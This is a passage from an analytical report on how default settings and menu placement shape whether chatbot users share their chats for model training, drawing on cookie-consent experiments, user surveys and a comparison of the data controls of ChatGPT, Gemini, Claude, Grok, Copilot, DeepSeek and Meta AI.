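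With the negative wording, the gap was six points in the opposite direction. In the formula, $x - y$ is $-6$, which is possible only if at least 6% of people went against the default or if the gap arose by chance. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may have been chance. People may also have misread the question. To be contacted, they had to answer "No" to "Do NOT notify me", and many who wanted the surveys probably clicked "Yes". The wording changed agreement by more than sixty points, far more than any default did, which is a good reason to keep negatives out of the labels of data settings.

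Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the original sample was too small, or that people's attitudes to online surveys had changed in twenty years. They also repeated a well-known experiment on organ donation, and there the default did work. Consent was 73.5% when donating was the default and 62.5% when it was not, compared with 82% and 42% in the original experiment. The gap was 11 percentage points, about a quarter of the original 40.

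Effects that shrink when a study is repeated are a sign of publication bias, which arises when studies with striking results are published and the rest are not. Johnson and colleagues had about 39 people for each row of the table. With groups that small, and around 70% of people agreeing, a gap between groups has to reach about 20 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 10 points, nearly all the studies that found a significant effect would report one of about 20 points or more.

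Two papers from 2022 disagree about the average effect of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as defaults. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise agreement on a yes-or-no choice from 50% to 69%. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. After they corrected for studies missing because of publication bias, the average fell to 0.04, which would raise agreement from 50% to about 52%. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), cited by Chandrashekar and colleagues, found larger effects in published trials than in those run by American government "nudge units".

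Defaults may still affect what people choose. Both papers average over many kinds of nudge, including reminders, labels and social comparisons. Maier and colleagues found that effects varied so widely that some nudges could work well even if the average one did not. Mertens and colleagues found the largest effects among changes to the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults.

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults alone in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019) and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 77%. The effects varied a good deal and were larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones. The average is probably too high as well, because it comes from the same kind of literature.

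Publication bias is a poor explanation for the German cookie result, however. Each notice had about 4,000 visitors, so even a small effect would have been statistically significant, and chance could not plausibly produce a gap of 83 points. Cookiebot's logs show a gap of 93 points on other websites. Publication bias is a better reason to discount the smaller studies.

### From a cookie notice to a training switch

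The default in a chatbot is more powerful than the cookie experiment suggests. The German shop's site blocked optional cookies until a visitor agreed, so visitors who ignored the notice got none, whereas someone who ignores a training switch that is on by default shares their chats. About 4,000 people saw the notice with ticked boxes, and only some 230 of them (around 6%) declined everything. If ignoring the notice had counted as agreeing, up to 94% of them would have shared some data.

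That figure is too high as a forecast for chatbots, since most visitors to the shop stayed for less than ten seconds and had no reason to think about its cookies. Chatbot users come back for months, read news stories about training, and have time to change their minds if they can find the switch. They also have more at stake, since a person may care little that a shop knows which kettle they looked at but care a great deal about who reads their account of a divorce. In the terms used above, $v$ is larger for chats, so the default should decide for fewer people.

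Higher stakes may help people resist defaults and button design, but how much is uncertain, because people have to notice the stakes first. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, quadrupling the price made no significant difference to what participants chose, although they had reason to think the money was real. The default in the retirement plan also had a large effect on an important choice.

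Trust can make people more willing to consent. Some of Nouwens and colleagues' participants said they accepted or refused depending on whether they trusted the website, and Farronato and colleagues found that people consented more often on sites they normally visited. People are likely to extend the same trust to a chatbot they use every day, and to assume that its default settings are good advice.

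People see dozens of cookie notices and often click to get rid of them. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) estimated in *Designing Consent* that people would gain far more from making one choice for the whole browser than from better-designed notices on every site. In a May 2026 summary, Farronato and colleagues estimated that this gain would be 150% larger than the gain from banning manipulative designs.

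A user makes one decision about an account-wide training setting, so deciding carefully takes little effort, and the habit of clicking "Agree" should be weaker on a screen that appears once. But a mistake on the training prompt affects every conversation until the user notices it, whereas a mistake on a cookie notice affects one site. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, 73.7% of people said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel the plan after the free month. Cancelling a subscription stops the charges, but turning off training does not remove earlier chats from a finished model.

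Farronato and colleagues also found that, if every website must ask separately, people do best when the notice shows all the options clearly and treats silence as acceptance. This result depends on how many people accept when asked neutrally, which was more than half for cookies, so it supports opt-out training only if enough people would also agree to have their chats used. Measuring that share would require a prompt with nothing preselected.

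The ranking of these effects probably carries over to AI products better than their size. In most of the cookie studies, preselection and a hidden refusal option had large effects, while the colour and order of buttons had small ones. A reviewer with limited time to assess a chatbot's consent screen should therefore first check the default setting and the number of steps needed to refuse, then the colour and order of the buttons.

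Only the companies can measure the size of this effect in their own products. A provider could show a random half of new users a switch that starts on and the other half one that starts off, then publish the share of each group that ends up with training on. If a provider reports only that 90% of users leave training on, it has given $x$ without $y$, and the default could have decided the setting for anywhere from none to all of those users.

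## Do people find and use controls placed deep in a menu?

Few users find and use these controls. In surveys of UK chatbot users, 14% to 29% knew they could opt out of training, and 7% said they had done so. The cookie experiments could not have shown this, because a cookie notice appears automatically, while users must find a training switch themselves.

### Opt-outs on ordinary websites

Websites were making privacy choices hard to find long before chatbots arrived, and researchers have studied websites more closely. In *An Empirical Analysis of Data Deletion and Opt-Out Choices on 150 Websites*, Habib, Zou and colleagues (2019) manually reviewed English-language sites ranging from very popular to little visited. On each site, a researcher checked the home page, privacy policy and account settings, and recorded any way to stop marketing emails, stop targeted advertising or delete personal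 data.

Nearly 90% of the sites whose privacy policies mentioned marketing emails or targeted ads offered an opt-out, and 74% of sites offered some way to delete data, but these choices were often hard to use. Only 27 sites linked directly to a deletion tool or request form, while 81 just gave instructions for making a request. More than 80% of the policies left out something important, such as whether an advertising opt-out would stop all tracking, or how long a deletion would take. Some links led to pages with no opt-out on them. The policies also put these choices under different headings, so someone who had found the opt-out on one site would have to search again on the next.

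Habib and colleagues cite a sweep in which the Global Privacy Enforcement Network, a group of data protection authorities, found similar gaps. Only half of the websites and apps it examined explained in their privacy policy how to have personal data removed.

An expert's opinion that a control is confusing doesn't prove that people get confused, so Habib, Pearman and colleagues (2020), in *It's a scavenger hunt*, watched 24 people in Pittsburgh try to use such controls on nine websites. The researchers gave each person two tasks, framed as everyday annoyances. One was to stop recurring ads for a pair of shoes the participant had supposedly searched for a month earlier. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and got a hint if they were stuck or had not finished after eight minutes.

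Participants had the most trouble finding and recognising the right page. They picked the wrong entry from a site's navigation menu or did not know what to put in a written request, and many resorted to reading help pages or emailing the company. Controls in the account settings were easier for them than those described in the privacy policy.

The number of steps does not explain that last result very well. Habib and colleagues counted the minimum number of actions each control needed, and all three account-settings controls took nine. The six reached through a privacy policy took 5, 9, 9, 10, 16 and 46, so half of them needed no more actions than the account-settings controls, which people found easier. The 46 was for a deletion request at the *New York Times*, whose form had 22 checkboxes when the team first examined it. Presumably people expect to find these controls in their account settings,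 and nine steps through familiar pages are easier than five through a legal document. But the study used nine different websites and 24 people, so the quality of each site could account for some of the difference.

This is mildly encouraging for chatbots, since their training switches tend to be in account settings. But Habib's participants had advantages over ordinary users. They had a clear goal, a researcher in the room and a $20 gift card, and could reasonably assume that what they were looking for existed.

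Since 2020, California residents have had a legal right to stop companies from selling their personal data. *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous* (2020) examined how the 500 most popular US websites had implemented this right, and checked again six months later. The vast majority of sites with an opt-out used a "Do Not Sell" link that visitors had to notice, and few used a banner. Many of the links led to further obstacles, such as a form, or to wording that nudged people not to opt out. When the researchers tested these designs on 4,357 people, the designs lowered the share who opted out, including among people who were uncomfortable with the sale of their data, and left fewer people aware that they could opt out.

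### What chatbot users know about the training switch

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024, in a sample matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. Of these, 53.8% did not know that a company could use their data to improve a model. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out, and 76.5% were not sure.

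*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 British people who used a chatbot at least monthly. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of the invitation to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Of the respondents, 28.9% had known about the training opt-out, and 7.1% (15 people) had used it. By comparison, 31.3% had deleted their chat history, and 27% had removed sensitive details from something they typed.

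The gap between 14% and 29% is too wide to be due to chance. The wording may explain part of it, because Grosse and Ebert's participants could answer "not sure". Someone who vaguely remembered a switch might choose that in one survey and "yes" in another.

The 7.1% figure is based on only 15 people, so the true rate among users like these could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. It is also self-reported, and in privacy surveys people overstate how careful they are. In the same survey, 23.7% said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms, whereas an earlier British study cited by Malki and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of people clicked through to privacy policies. The two studies covered different kinds of people, but a gap that large suggests that some answers were exaggerated. Malki and colleagues also found that people who used several chatbots, or used them for work,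 were more likely to have opted out, though 15 cases are too few to show by how much.

Both surveys came before OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its agents had posted users' images online. News coverage of that leak mentioned the opt-out, so awareness of it may well have risen.

The law professor Theodore Christakis writes in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that a UK study found 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. The article summarises his longer paper, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), which attributes the figure to *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024).

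The 76% figure from Ive and colleagues does not hold up as a statement about chatbot users. Their 41 participants were mostly students and staff from university computer science circles, recruited through personal contacts. The abstract presents the figure as a lack of understanding of "the basics of privacy risks", but the matching survey score measures how many steps people took to protect themselves while chatting. On that score, 32% named none and 44% named only a limited number. Someone could understand the risks well and take a single precaution, such as never typing in a name. Ive and colleagues reasonably point out that people who work close to AI are probably better informed than most, so the real level of understanding may be poor. But the larger surveys are a better guide to it.

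Interviews help explain why few people use a control even after hearing of it. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), researchers interviewed 19 ChatGPT users, 14 of whom had been unaware of its privacy controls. At the time, ChatGPT had two ways to opt out of training. One was a switch that also turned off the chat history, which one participant called "something mandatory". The other was a form that didn't affect the history, but the link to it was inside a help article. After seeing these options, one participant said that "if it's not easy to find, I feel like the form will be complicated."

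That participant guessed how hard the form would be from how well it was hidden. An obscure location can put people off before they start, even if the steps are quick. So a company could simplify the form and see little change in its use, because people who had already given up would never find out.

Far more people say they intend to use privacy controls than actually use them. In *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026), 41% of 267 US chatbot users said they were likely or very likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. The question covered privacy settings in general, not just training, and the sample, recruited through social media and friends, was young and well educated. Only 7% of Malki's participants had opted out of training, so the 41% shouldn't be read as a forecast of how many people will change a setting.

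### What people think the switch does

Some people who reach the switch misunderstand it. Malki and colleagues showed participants an invented settings screen, modelled on ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and asked what opting out of training would most likely do. Of the participants, 54% correctly answered that the company would stop using their data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought opting out would also remove what the model had learned from them, and the remaining 10% expected the switch to do nothing.

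Deletion confused people in a similar way. About three-quarters thought pressing "delete all chats" would permanently erase the chats at once, though OpenAI may keep deleted chats for up to 30 days. 43% thought the model would, within days, lose the patterns it had learned from those chats.

People who wrongly think the switch does nothing will leave it alone and keep contributing data they would rather withhold. The more common mistake is to think the switch also covers past chats. People who believe this have no reason to hurry, because refusing next year seems as good as refusing today. This makes an opt-out that covers only future chats considerably worse than it looks. A line of text beside the switch, stating that earlier chats may already have been used in training, would correct the mistake.

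### A thousand people who would refuse

Suppose that 1,000 users would refuse training if somebody asked them plainly, and that the switch is on by default. To refuse, each of them has to learn that the control exists, decide to look for it, find it and complete the change. If the shares who get through each stage are $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$, the number who end up refusing is

$$1000 \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4$$

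The shares in the table are illustrative. The 20% who learn of the control is a round number between the results of the two British surveys, and the other three shares are invented. The last column shows how many people would refuse if everybody got through that one stage and the other shares stayed the same.

| Stage | Share who get through | People left | Refusals if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
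| Learn that the control exists | 20% | 200 | 315 |
| Look for it | 50% | 100 | 126 |
| Find it | 70% | 70 | 90 |
| Complete the change | 90% | 63 | 70 |

So 63 of the 1,000 people refuse, and the other 937 have their chats used for training against their wishes. No stage after the first looks alarming on its own, since half of the people who hear about the switch look for it and most of them find it.

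The last column is the most useful for deciding what to fix. Making the switch impossible to miss for people already looking for it would raise refusals only from 63 to 90, while telling everyone it exists would raise them to 315. Counting taps measures the last two stages, where the least can be gained here.

Depth in the menu does more harm than that suggests, because the stages affect one another. People also learn about a control by coming across it. Suppose that moving the switch to the first page of the settings raises the share of people who know about it from 20% to 30%, and the share of searchers who find it from 70% to 95%. Refusals would then about double, to 128. Bringing the control to users helps even more, because they learn about it without having to look for it. That is probably why ten students noticed and used the training opt-out more when Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026),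 in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, put it in a panel beside the chat.

The table's invented shares may be too pessimistic. Of the 61 people in Malki's survey who knew about the opt-out, a quarter had used it. Some of the 61 were surely happy to let a company train on their chats. If only half of them minded, then about half of those who minded had opted out, compared with 31.5% in the table. Fewer people would then be lost after learning about the control than the table assumes, and not knowing about it would explain even more of the loss.

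Surveys cannot measure the middle stages properly, because people forget what they clicked and few could say which page of a menu they gave up on. A provider could count from its own logs how many accounts opened the settings, how many reached the data controls and how many changed the switch.

A published opt-out rate alone cannot show how many people merely kept the default or how well the control works. Suppose a provider announced that 2.5% of its users had opted out. The table predicts that rate if 40% of all users want to refuse and 6.3% of them succeed, but the rate would be the same if only 5% wanted to refuse and half of them succeeded. The control fails about two in five of all users in the first case and one in forty in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the provider would have to publish figures for the earlier stages and ask a sample of users what they wanted.

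### Do people who leave the switch on simply not mind?

One objection is that people say they care about privacy but do nothing about it, which researchers call the privacy paradox. On one view, what people do is better evidence of their preferences than what they say. By this reasoning, if 93% of users leave training on, they have weighed a slightly better chatbot against a small risk and decided that they don't mind.

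Surveys of attitudes to chatbots offer some support for this. Christakis reports a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 US consumers in which 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. Respondents also named data privacy and security as the main condition for trusting the technology. The same article cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey in which 45% of US adults thought chatbot companies should never store health information.

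In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that people's behavior in a particular situation shows how they judged one risk in that situation, not how much they value privacy overall. Stated attitudes are usually about privacy in general, so they can differ from behavior without contradicting it, just as someone can value their health and still eat a doughnut. Solove adds that managing privacy service by service is an endless job that nobody could do thoroughly, so neglecting it shows little about how much people care.

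Inaction can reveal a preference only if the person knew they could act. Most users in both British surveys did not know, or were not sure, that they could opt out of training. The participants in Habib's lab study wanted to opt out, because that was their task, yet they struggled. An observer who saw only the outcome could easily have concluded that some of them didn't mind.

Ive and colleagues' experiment has a similar problem. They found that participants who knew a lot about privacy still shared freely with the chatbot, and connected this with the privacy paradox. But they had told all participants beforehand that the conversations would be anonymised, stored locally and not sent to any outside AI company. Sharing freely after a credible promise of confidentiality is consistent with caring about privacy.

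None of this proves that most users would refuse training if they could, and Malki's survey gives reason to doubt it. Participants rated how much ten scenarios worried them, and training on users' chats came last. Of all 211 participants, 73.9% were not at all or only slightly concerned about it, and about a quarter were more concerned. Of the 61 who knew of the opt-out, about a quarter had used it. The opt-out might work tolerably for people who know about it, if nearly all of those who minded training had refused. Malki and colleagues do not report whether the people who were worried were the ones who opted out.

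People's answers depended heavily on how the survey described the practice. This is a better reply to the finding than Solove's distinction between general and specific attitudes, which helps little because the question was about training specifically. Only 9% chose one of the top two levels of concern when asked about a company using chats to train and improve its models, but 30% did when asked about information used in training remaining in the model even after somebody deletes the original. The second scenario describes a consequence of the first. Malki and colleagues suspect that many people hear "training" as ordinary product improvement. A switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone" encourages the same interpretation, so people may be leaving it on because the more worrying consequence has not occurred to them.

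If one sentence of description can triple the level of concern, the existing opt-out figures are weak evidence of what informed users would choose. But low concern does not always come from ignorance, since some people understand training well and are happy to contribute. Describing only the worst consequence would also be as slanted as describing only the benefit.

Fourteen of Malki's participants expressed distrust or cynicism, doubting that companies would put privacy above profit or considering the matter already lost. One thought that even avoiding the app was no protection, since "you're still hoovered up as a data point". These people may object to training and know about the switch, yet leave it on because they don't believe that turning it off will change anything. A better menu would do little for them. They would need a reason to believe the company, such as an outside audit showing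 that chats from opted-out accounts stay out of the training data.

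## Where are the data controls in AI chat products, and what do they cover?

In most of the big chatbots, one switch in the account settings controls whether the user's chats are used for training. It is on by default, and users lose little or nothing by turning it off, but doing so doesn't stop some uses that people would probably expect it to stop. But Gemini's switch also controls whether chats stay in the user's history, and Meta AI offers no clear way to refuse training.

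### Two studies of the companies' documents

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the full study behind the Stanford article on six US developers. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links to anything about the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each product to collect the documents linked from its sign-up screens and settings. This gave them 28 documents, as they stood in May 2025. They sorted passages by hand into categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second person checked each researcher's work.

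Six of the documents came from OpenAI. At nearly every company, the main policy left out practices that a secondary page disclosed. Amazon's policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice inside Nova, Amazon's chatbot.

King and colleagues are inconsistent about Google. They write that Google and Meta "do not share clear routes to opt-out", but their summary table credits Google with a clear opt-out and marks Meta as "Not Specified". This is probably because the name of Google's control refers to saving activity, which some readers would count as a training opt-out and others would not. The paper also has smaller errors. According to the abstract, all six companies appear to train on chats by default, but the table leaves Amazon unspecified, and a footnote describes Anthropic's 2025 change of default the wrong way round. The main finding still holds, but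 anyone quoting a single cell of the table should check it against the text.

Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using policies, help pages and screens that he captured between 1 and 23 February 2026. He left out Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI because they are built into larger platforms whose settings also matter. He also recorded what users lose by opting out.

Both studies cover what companies tell their users, but neither could test whether companies keep opted-out chats out of training.

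### Seven products compared

The facts in the table differ in age. Those for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's help pages of autumn 2026, and those for Gemini come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying Q&A, which Google updated in October 2026. The rows for Claude, Grok and DeepSeek come from Christakis's February captures. The rows for Copilot and Meta AI come mainly from King and colleagues' documents from May 2025, so Microsoft and Meta may have moved or renamed some switches since then. The defaults have probably changed less, since Barrett found in September 2026 that most major chatbots still trained on consumer chats.

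| Product and date | Training default | Control and how to reach it | Cost of refusing | Retention | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, autumn 2026 | On | "Improve the model for everyone", under Settings, Data controls (six clicks on the web, four taps on a phone), or a request in the privacy portal | None; chat history stays | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days | Rated conversations; Daybreak sessions; separate controls for voice and Codex environments |
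| Gemini, October 2026 | On | "Keep activity", in Gemini Apps activity | New chats are not saved; some connected apps and Tasks stop working | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; up to three years for reviewed chats | Feedback, with up to 24 hours of chats; anonymised data |
| Claude, February 2026 | On | "Help Improve Claude", under Settings, Privacy | None stated | Back-end copies for 30 days, or up to five years with training on | Chats that safety filters flag |
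| Grok, February 2026 | On | On X: Settings and privacy, Privacy and safety, Grok & Third-party Collaborators; the standalone Grok has its own control | None; Grok still works | 30 days for deleted and private chats | Rated conversations |
| DeepSeek, February 2026 | Policy allows training; default unclear | Policy mentions an opt-out without a clear path | Unclear | Not established | Not established |
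| Copilot, May 2025 | On | An opt-out exists; location not established | Not established | Periodic deletion | No training on the contents of uploaded files or on signed-in users under 18 |
| Meta AI, May 2025 | On | No clear opt-out | Does not apply | No fixed period | No training on private messages |

Some of these entries are new since the two studies. Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default in September 2025, after King's team had collected its documents, but the paper accounts for the change. Google's current help page gives a clear way to opt out, which the team could not find. Users can turn off Keep activity if they don't want reviewers to use their future chats to improve Google's services. OpenAI started testing adverts in February 2026 and has since expanded them to more regions. It has also added an exception, missing from Christakis's table, for Daybreak, a programme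 for sensitive work such as cybersecurity.

The click counts are an incomplete measure of how hard it is to refuse. ChatGPT on the web and the invented Pellow both require six clicks. But a person looking for a privacy control in ChatGPT would probably try "Data controls" first, whereas Pellow's users had to guess that the control was under "Experience" and then "Advanced". Oddly, the switch in ChatGPT's web version is not in the list itself, so the user has to click the label to reach it and then click "Done".

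### ChatGPT's label and its two ways out

Next to the switch, OpenAI explains that allowing training "makes ChatGPT better for you and everyone who uses it". King and colleagues call this "guiltshaming" because it presents the company's interest as the public's and makes refusing look selfish. This is their interpretation of the wording, as they did not test how users react to it. The explanation also states openly that OpenAI will train on the user's content. The label leaves this out, so someone who only skims the label sees the sales pitch without the disclosure.

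Users can also refuse through OpenAI's privacy portal, a separate site for data requests, by choosing "do not train on my content". The two routes date from 2023, when people could refuse without losing their chat history only by using a separate form. In spring 2024 OpenAI separated the training choice from chat history, and the technology site BGR reported that users on both the Free and Plus plans could now refuse training and keep their chats. OpenAI still has both routes, although the original reason for the second no longer applies.

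On 9 September 2026 the developer Edoardo Contente argued in a widely shared thread that the two controls made it look as if OpenAI could train on a user's data even after they had turned off the switch. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said the company respects the choice wherever the user makes it. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog critical of the industry, gives both sides and agrees with OpenAI on the facts, because OpenAI's documentation says either control is enough to opt out.

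That is true of ordinary conversations, but the two routes have not always covered the same things. According to OpenAI's policy page in March 2026, a portal request also applied to Sora, its video product, while the switch in ChatGPT did not. By August the page no longer mentioned Sora, and OpenAI warned there that neither route changes the separate setting for full Codex environments. Contente was wrong about chats, but he reasonably suspected that one refusal might not cover everything. If the two routes are as independent as Sottiaux described, the switch may also still show "on" for someone who refused through the portal.

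A user without an account can turn the switch off, but only for the browser they are using. OpenAI may train on activity in Daybreak sessions even with the switch off. The company says it needs this material to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. That is a fair reason, and people in such a programme can learn of the rule more easily than most users. But the exceptions are spread over several pages. OpenAI's short help page *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync* states that with the switch off "new conversations will not be used to improve our models", and mentions neither Daybreak nor feedback.

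Leaving the switch on also allows people to read chats to improve the model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (September 2026) described Project Lily, in which contractors reviewed real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had removed the usernames, but summaries from ChatGPT's memory could still give reviewers context about the user. A user whose job, town and illness are stored there may still be identifiable. Christakis found that all five providers he examined reserve the right to have people read chats, and that only Gemini warned users about it in the interface.

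### Did ChatGPT's switch turn itself back on?

While Contente and Sottiaux were arguing, a different complaint spread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. On 9 or 10 September, a user reported that OpenAI kept re-enabling the training setting. The user had turned it off, "made a careful note" of when, and later found it on again. According to The AI Downside, others described the same thing. One had turned the setting off the week before and found it on that morning, and another noticed the change after resubscribing and updating the app.

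Several people in the thread, particularly in the EU, had seen no reset, and some said their switch had stayed off for years. An OpenAI employee replied that the company takes "painstaking care to respect people's privacy" and goes well beyond its legal duties, but did not explain the reported resets.

Nobody has established the cause. The AI Downside suggests that some app updates or account changes, such as a paid subscription lapsing to the free plan, may reset the setting. This would fit the person who had resubscribed. Updates alone seem a less likely cause, because OpenAI says the setting belongs to the account and not to a device, so a new version of the app should read the stored choice. Some people may have checked a second account. Others may have been signed out, in which case a new browser would show the switch in its default position. Some may have misremembered, though that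 is less likely for the person who took notes.

A deliberate reset is possible, but there is no evidence of one, and OpenAI would gain little from it. If 7% of users had opted out, as in Malki's British survey, turning data use back on for all of them would add only about 7.5% to the number of people whose chats OpenAI could use, and it would break a public promise. However, the chats of people who opt out may be more useful to a model developer than the average user's, since Malki and colleagues found that people who used chatbots for work were more likely to opt out.

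The thread cannot show how common the problem was, because people whose switch was still off had little reason to post, although a few did. It also has too few posts from Europe to show that the EU differs. If OpenAI logs each change to the setting, it could find out by counting the accounts that went from off to on without the user doing anything. Until it publishes such a count, users can only check the switch now and then, especially after changing plans.

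### Gemini's "Keep activity"

While Gemini's Keep activity setting is on, Google saves a user's chats in their activity log and uses them to develop its services, including by training models. Human reviewers read some of them. If the user turns the setting off, Google doesn't add future chats to the log or use them for training. It still keeps them for 72 hours, partly so that Gemini can use the last 24 hours of a conversation as context for its replies.

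Somebody who returns to the same conversation for weeks, about a work project or an illness, therefore has to choose between saving it and keeping it out of training. Christakis describes this as tying everyday usability to wider processing. Refusing also disables features that have little to do with chat history. With Keep activity off, Gemini cannot connect to Google Workspace to look things up in the user's email, and the user loses Tasks, in which Gemini operates a remote browser or computer. Phone and messaging connections on Android phones keep working.

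Some of this is defensible. A task that runs for hours needs somewhere to store its progress, and users can hardly expect a saved history if they have stopped Google from saving their chats. Using one setting for both storage and training is harder to defend. The two can be separated, and since 2024 ChatGPT has let users keep chats in their history without having them used for training. Google already separates them for recordings from Gemini Live, its voice mode. It stores the audio, video and screen recordings in the same activity log, but does not use them to improve its services unless the user turns on a separate setting.

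Google makes the same distinction in the legal grounds it gives in the EU and UK. It relies on consent for recordings, but for chats it relies mainly on its "legitimate interests", which do not require it to ask first. Google can evidently build an opt-in control within Gemini, but has chosen to do so only for recordings.

Turning on the recordings setting lets Google use recordings already in the user's activity log as well as future ones, but turning it off later affects only future recordings. This is partly because training is hard to undo, but there is no technical reason why opting in must include past recordings. Users who opt in may have forgotten what they said near the phone months earlier.

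Google continues two other uses of chats after a user turns the switch off. It says that Gemini's settings do not control the processing of chats "to create anonymised data to improve Google services". Human reviewers may also still read chats to protect Google, its users and the public. Deleting the activity log does not remove chats that reviewers have already seen, because Google has disconnected them from the account. Google keeps those chats for up to three years.

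Users can avoid the main trade-off by using temporary chats, which Google does not train on, and leaving the Keep activity setting on for everything else. But they have to choose a temporary chat before they start typing, and a conversation about a recipe can unexpectedly turn into one about a diagnosis.

### A thumbs-up can undo a refusal

Christakis found that xAI, the company behind Grok, has the same feedback exception as OpenAI. If a user rates an answer, either company can train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out. Christakis notes that xAI states this rule on a help page but not on the screen where people opt out.

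Google's rule is broader in one respect, because when someone with Keep activity off sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats as context, along with uploads and any data those chats drew from connected apps. Trained reviewers read feedback, and Google may use it to develop its models and keep it for up to three years. A user who rates a recipe could therefore also share a chat about a blood test from earlier that day.

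These rules can release a lot of text even from people who seldom rate anything. Suppose a user rates one answer in fifty, at random, in conversations of ten answers. By the formula for repeated prompts, $1 - (1 - p)^n$, with $p$ at 2% and $n$ at 10, the user releases about 18% of their conversations. Under a 24-hour rule, a chat is released if any rating follows within a day. If the same person gets 30 answers a day, a given chat has about a 45% chance of being released with a later rating. These rating and usage figures are invented, and real ratings probably cluster in a few frustrating conversations, which would lower both results. But longer conversations, which tend to contain the most information, are more likely to be released.

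There is a reasonable case for some rule like this. A developer can't use a thumbs-down without seeing the answer, and often the answer makes no sense without the question before it. Somebody who clicks the button also presumably wants the company to act on it. It is harder to justify taking the rest of the conversation, or the day's other chats, when the user has already refused in the settings. Refusing takes several deliberate steps, while rating takes one click on a button under every answer, so if the two conflict, the refusal is surely the better evidence of what the person wants. A short confirmation would remove most of the doubt, and Christakis recommends that feedback not silently override a refusal.

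### What a refusal covers at Claude, Grok, Copilot and DeepSeek

At Anthropic, the training choice also sets how long the company keeps back-end copies of a chat, which is 30 days if the user refuses training and up to five years if the user allows it. Christakis doubts that all users notice the connection. Anthropic introduced the switch in a prompt that existing users had to answer, and it shows new users the choice when they sign up, which makes this one of the more visible controls in his comparison. Deleting a conversation overrides the five-year period. Anthropic may still use chats that its safety filters flag, to improve those filters and for safety research. If a user reopens an old conversation, the current training setting applies to it, so a chat from before the 2025 change can become training data when the user adds a question.

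Grok is available in two places, each with its own control. On X, one tick-box covers both a person's public posts and their conversations with Grok, so nobody can allow training on the posts alone. Since 15 January 2026, X's terms of service have counted prompts and outputs as user content and given X a licence to use that content "for any purpose". Christakis thinks this appears to undercut the opt-out. The two can coexist, because X can hold a broad licence and still promise, through the tick-box, not to use the content for training. But users then rely on a setting that X could change, and the terms already permit the training.

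King and colleagues found that Microsoft had the most specific limits of the six developers. Microsoft said that it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data from Copilot chats before training, and that it does not train on the contents of uploaded files. Removing identifiers protects people less in a chat than in a form, because a long account of somebody's divorce may identify them even without a name. Microsoft also said it trained on data from Bing, MSN and people's interactions with its adverts.

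DeepSeek's case is worse for the user. Its privacy policy mentions training and a right to opt out, but Christakis could not find a clear description of where the control is or what it does.

### Meta AI's missing opt-out

King and colleagues found no clear way in Meta's documents to keep Meta AI chats out of training. Their table lists this as "Not Specified", meaning that the documents didn't address the question or were ambiguous, so a control could still exist. Joshi and colleagues went further and said there is no opt-out. Neither group identified a setting that users in the United States could use. People in the EU may have a legal right to object, regardless of the app's settings.

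Meta AI is harder to avoid than a standalone chatbot because Meta has put it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and Facebook. Meta also trains its AI on posts, photos and captions that people share on its products, but not on their private messages. It says it keeps information for as long as it needs it to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its interests, a standard that sets no fixed time limit.

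King and colleagues cite press interviews with contract workers who checked Meta AI transcripts and said they routinely had access to information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the material. ChatGPT and Gemini have a setting that users alarmed by this can turn off.

### Advertising that starts out personalised

ChatGPT's training switch does not control advertising. OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States on 9 February 2026, on the Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Christakis found that advert personalisation was on by default and drew on past chats and stored memories if the user also had memory on. Users can turn it off in Settings under Ads controls, where one switch covers personalisation and another covers past chats and memory. Neither switch removes the adverts. With personalisation off, OpenAI still chooses them based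 on the current conversation, according to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* as of October 2026.

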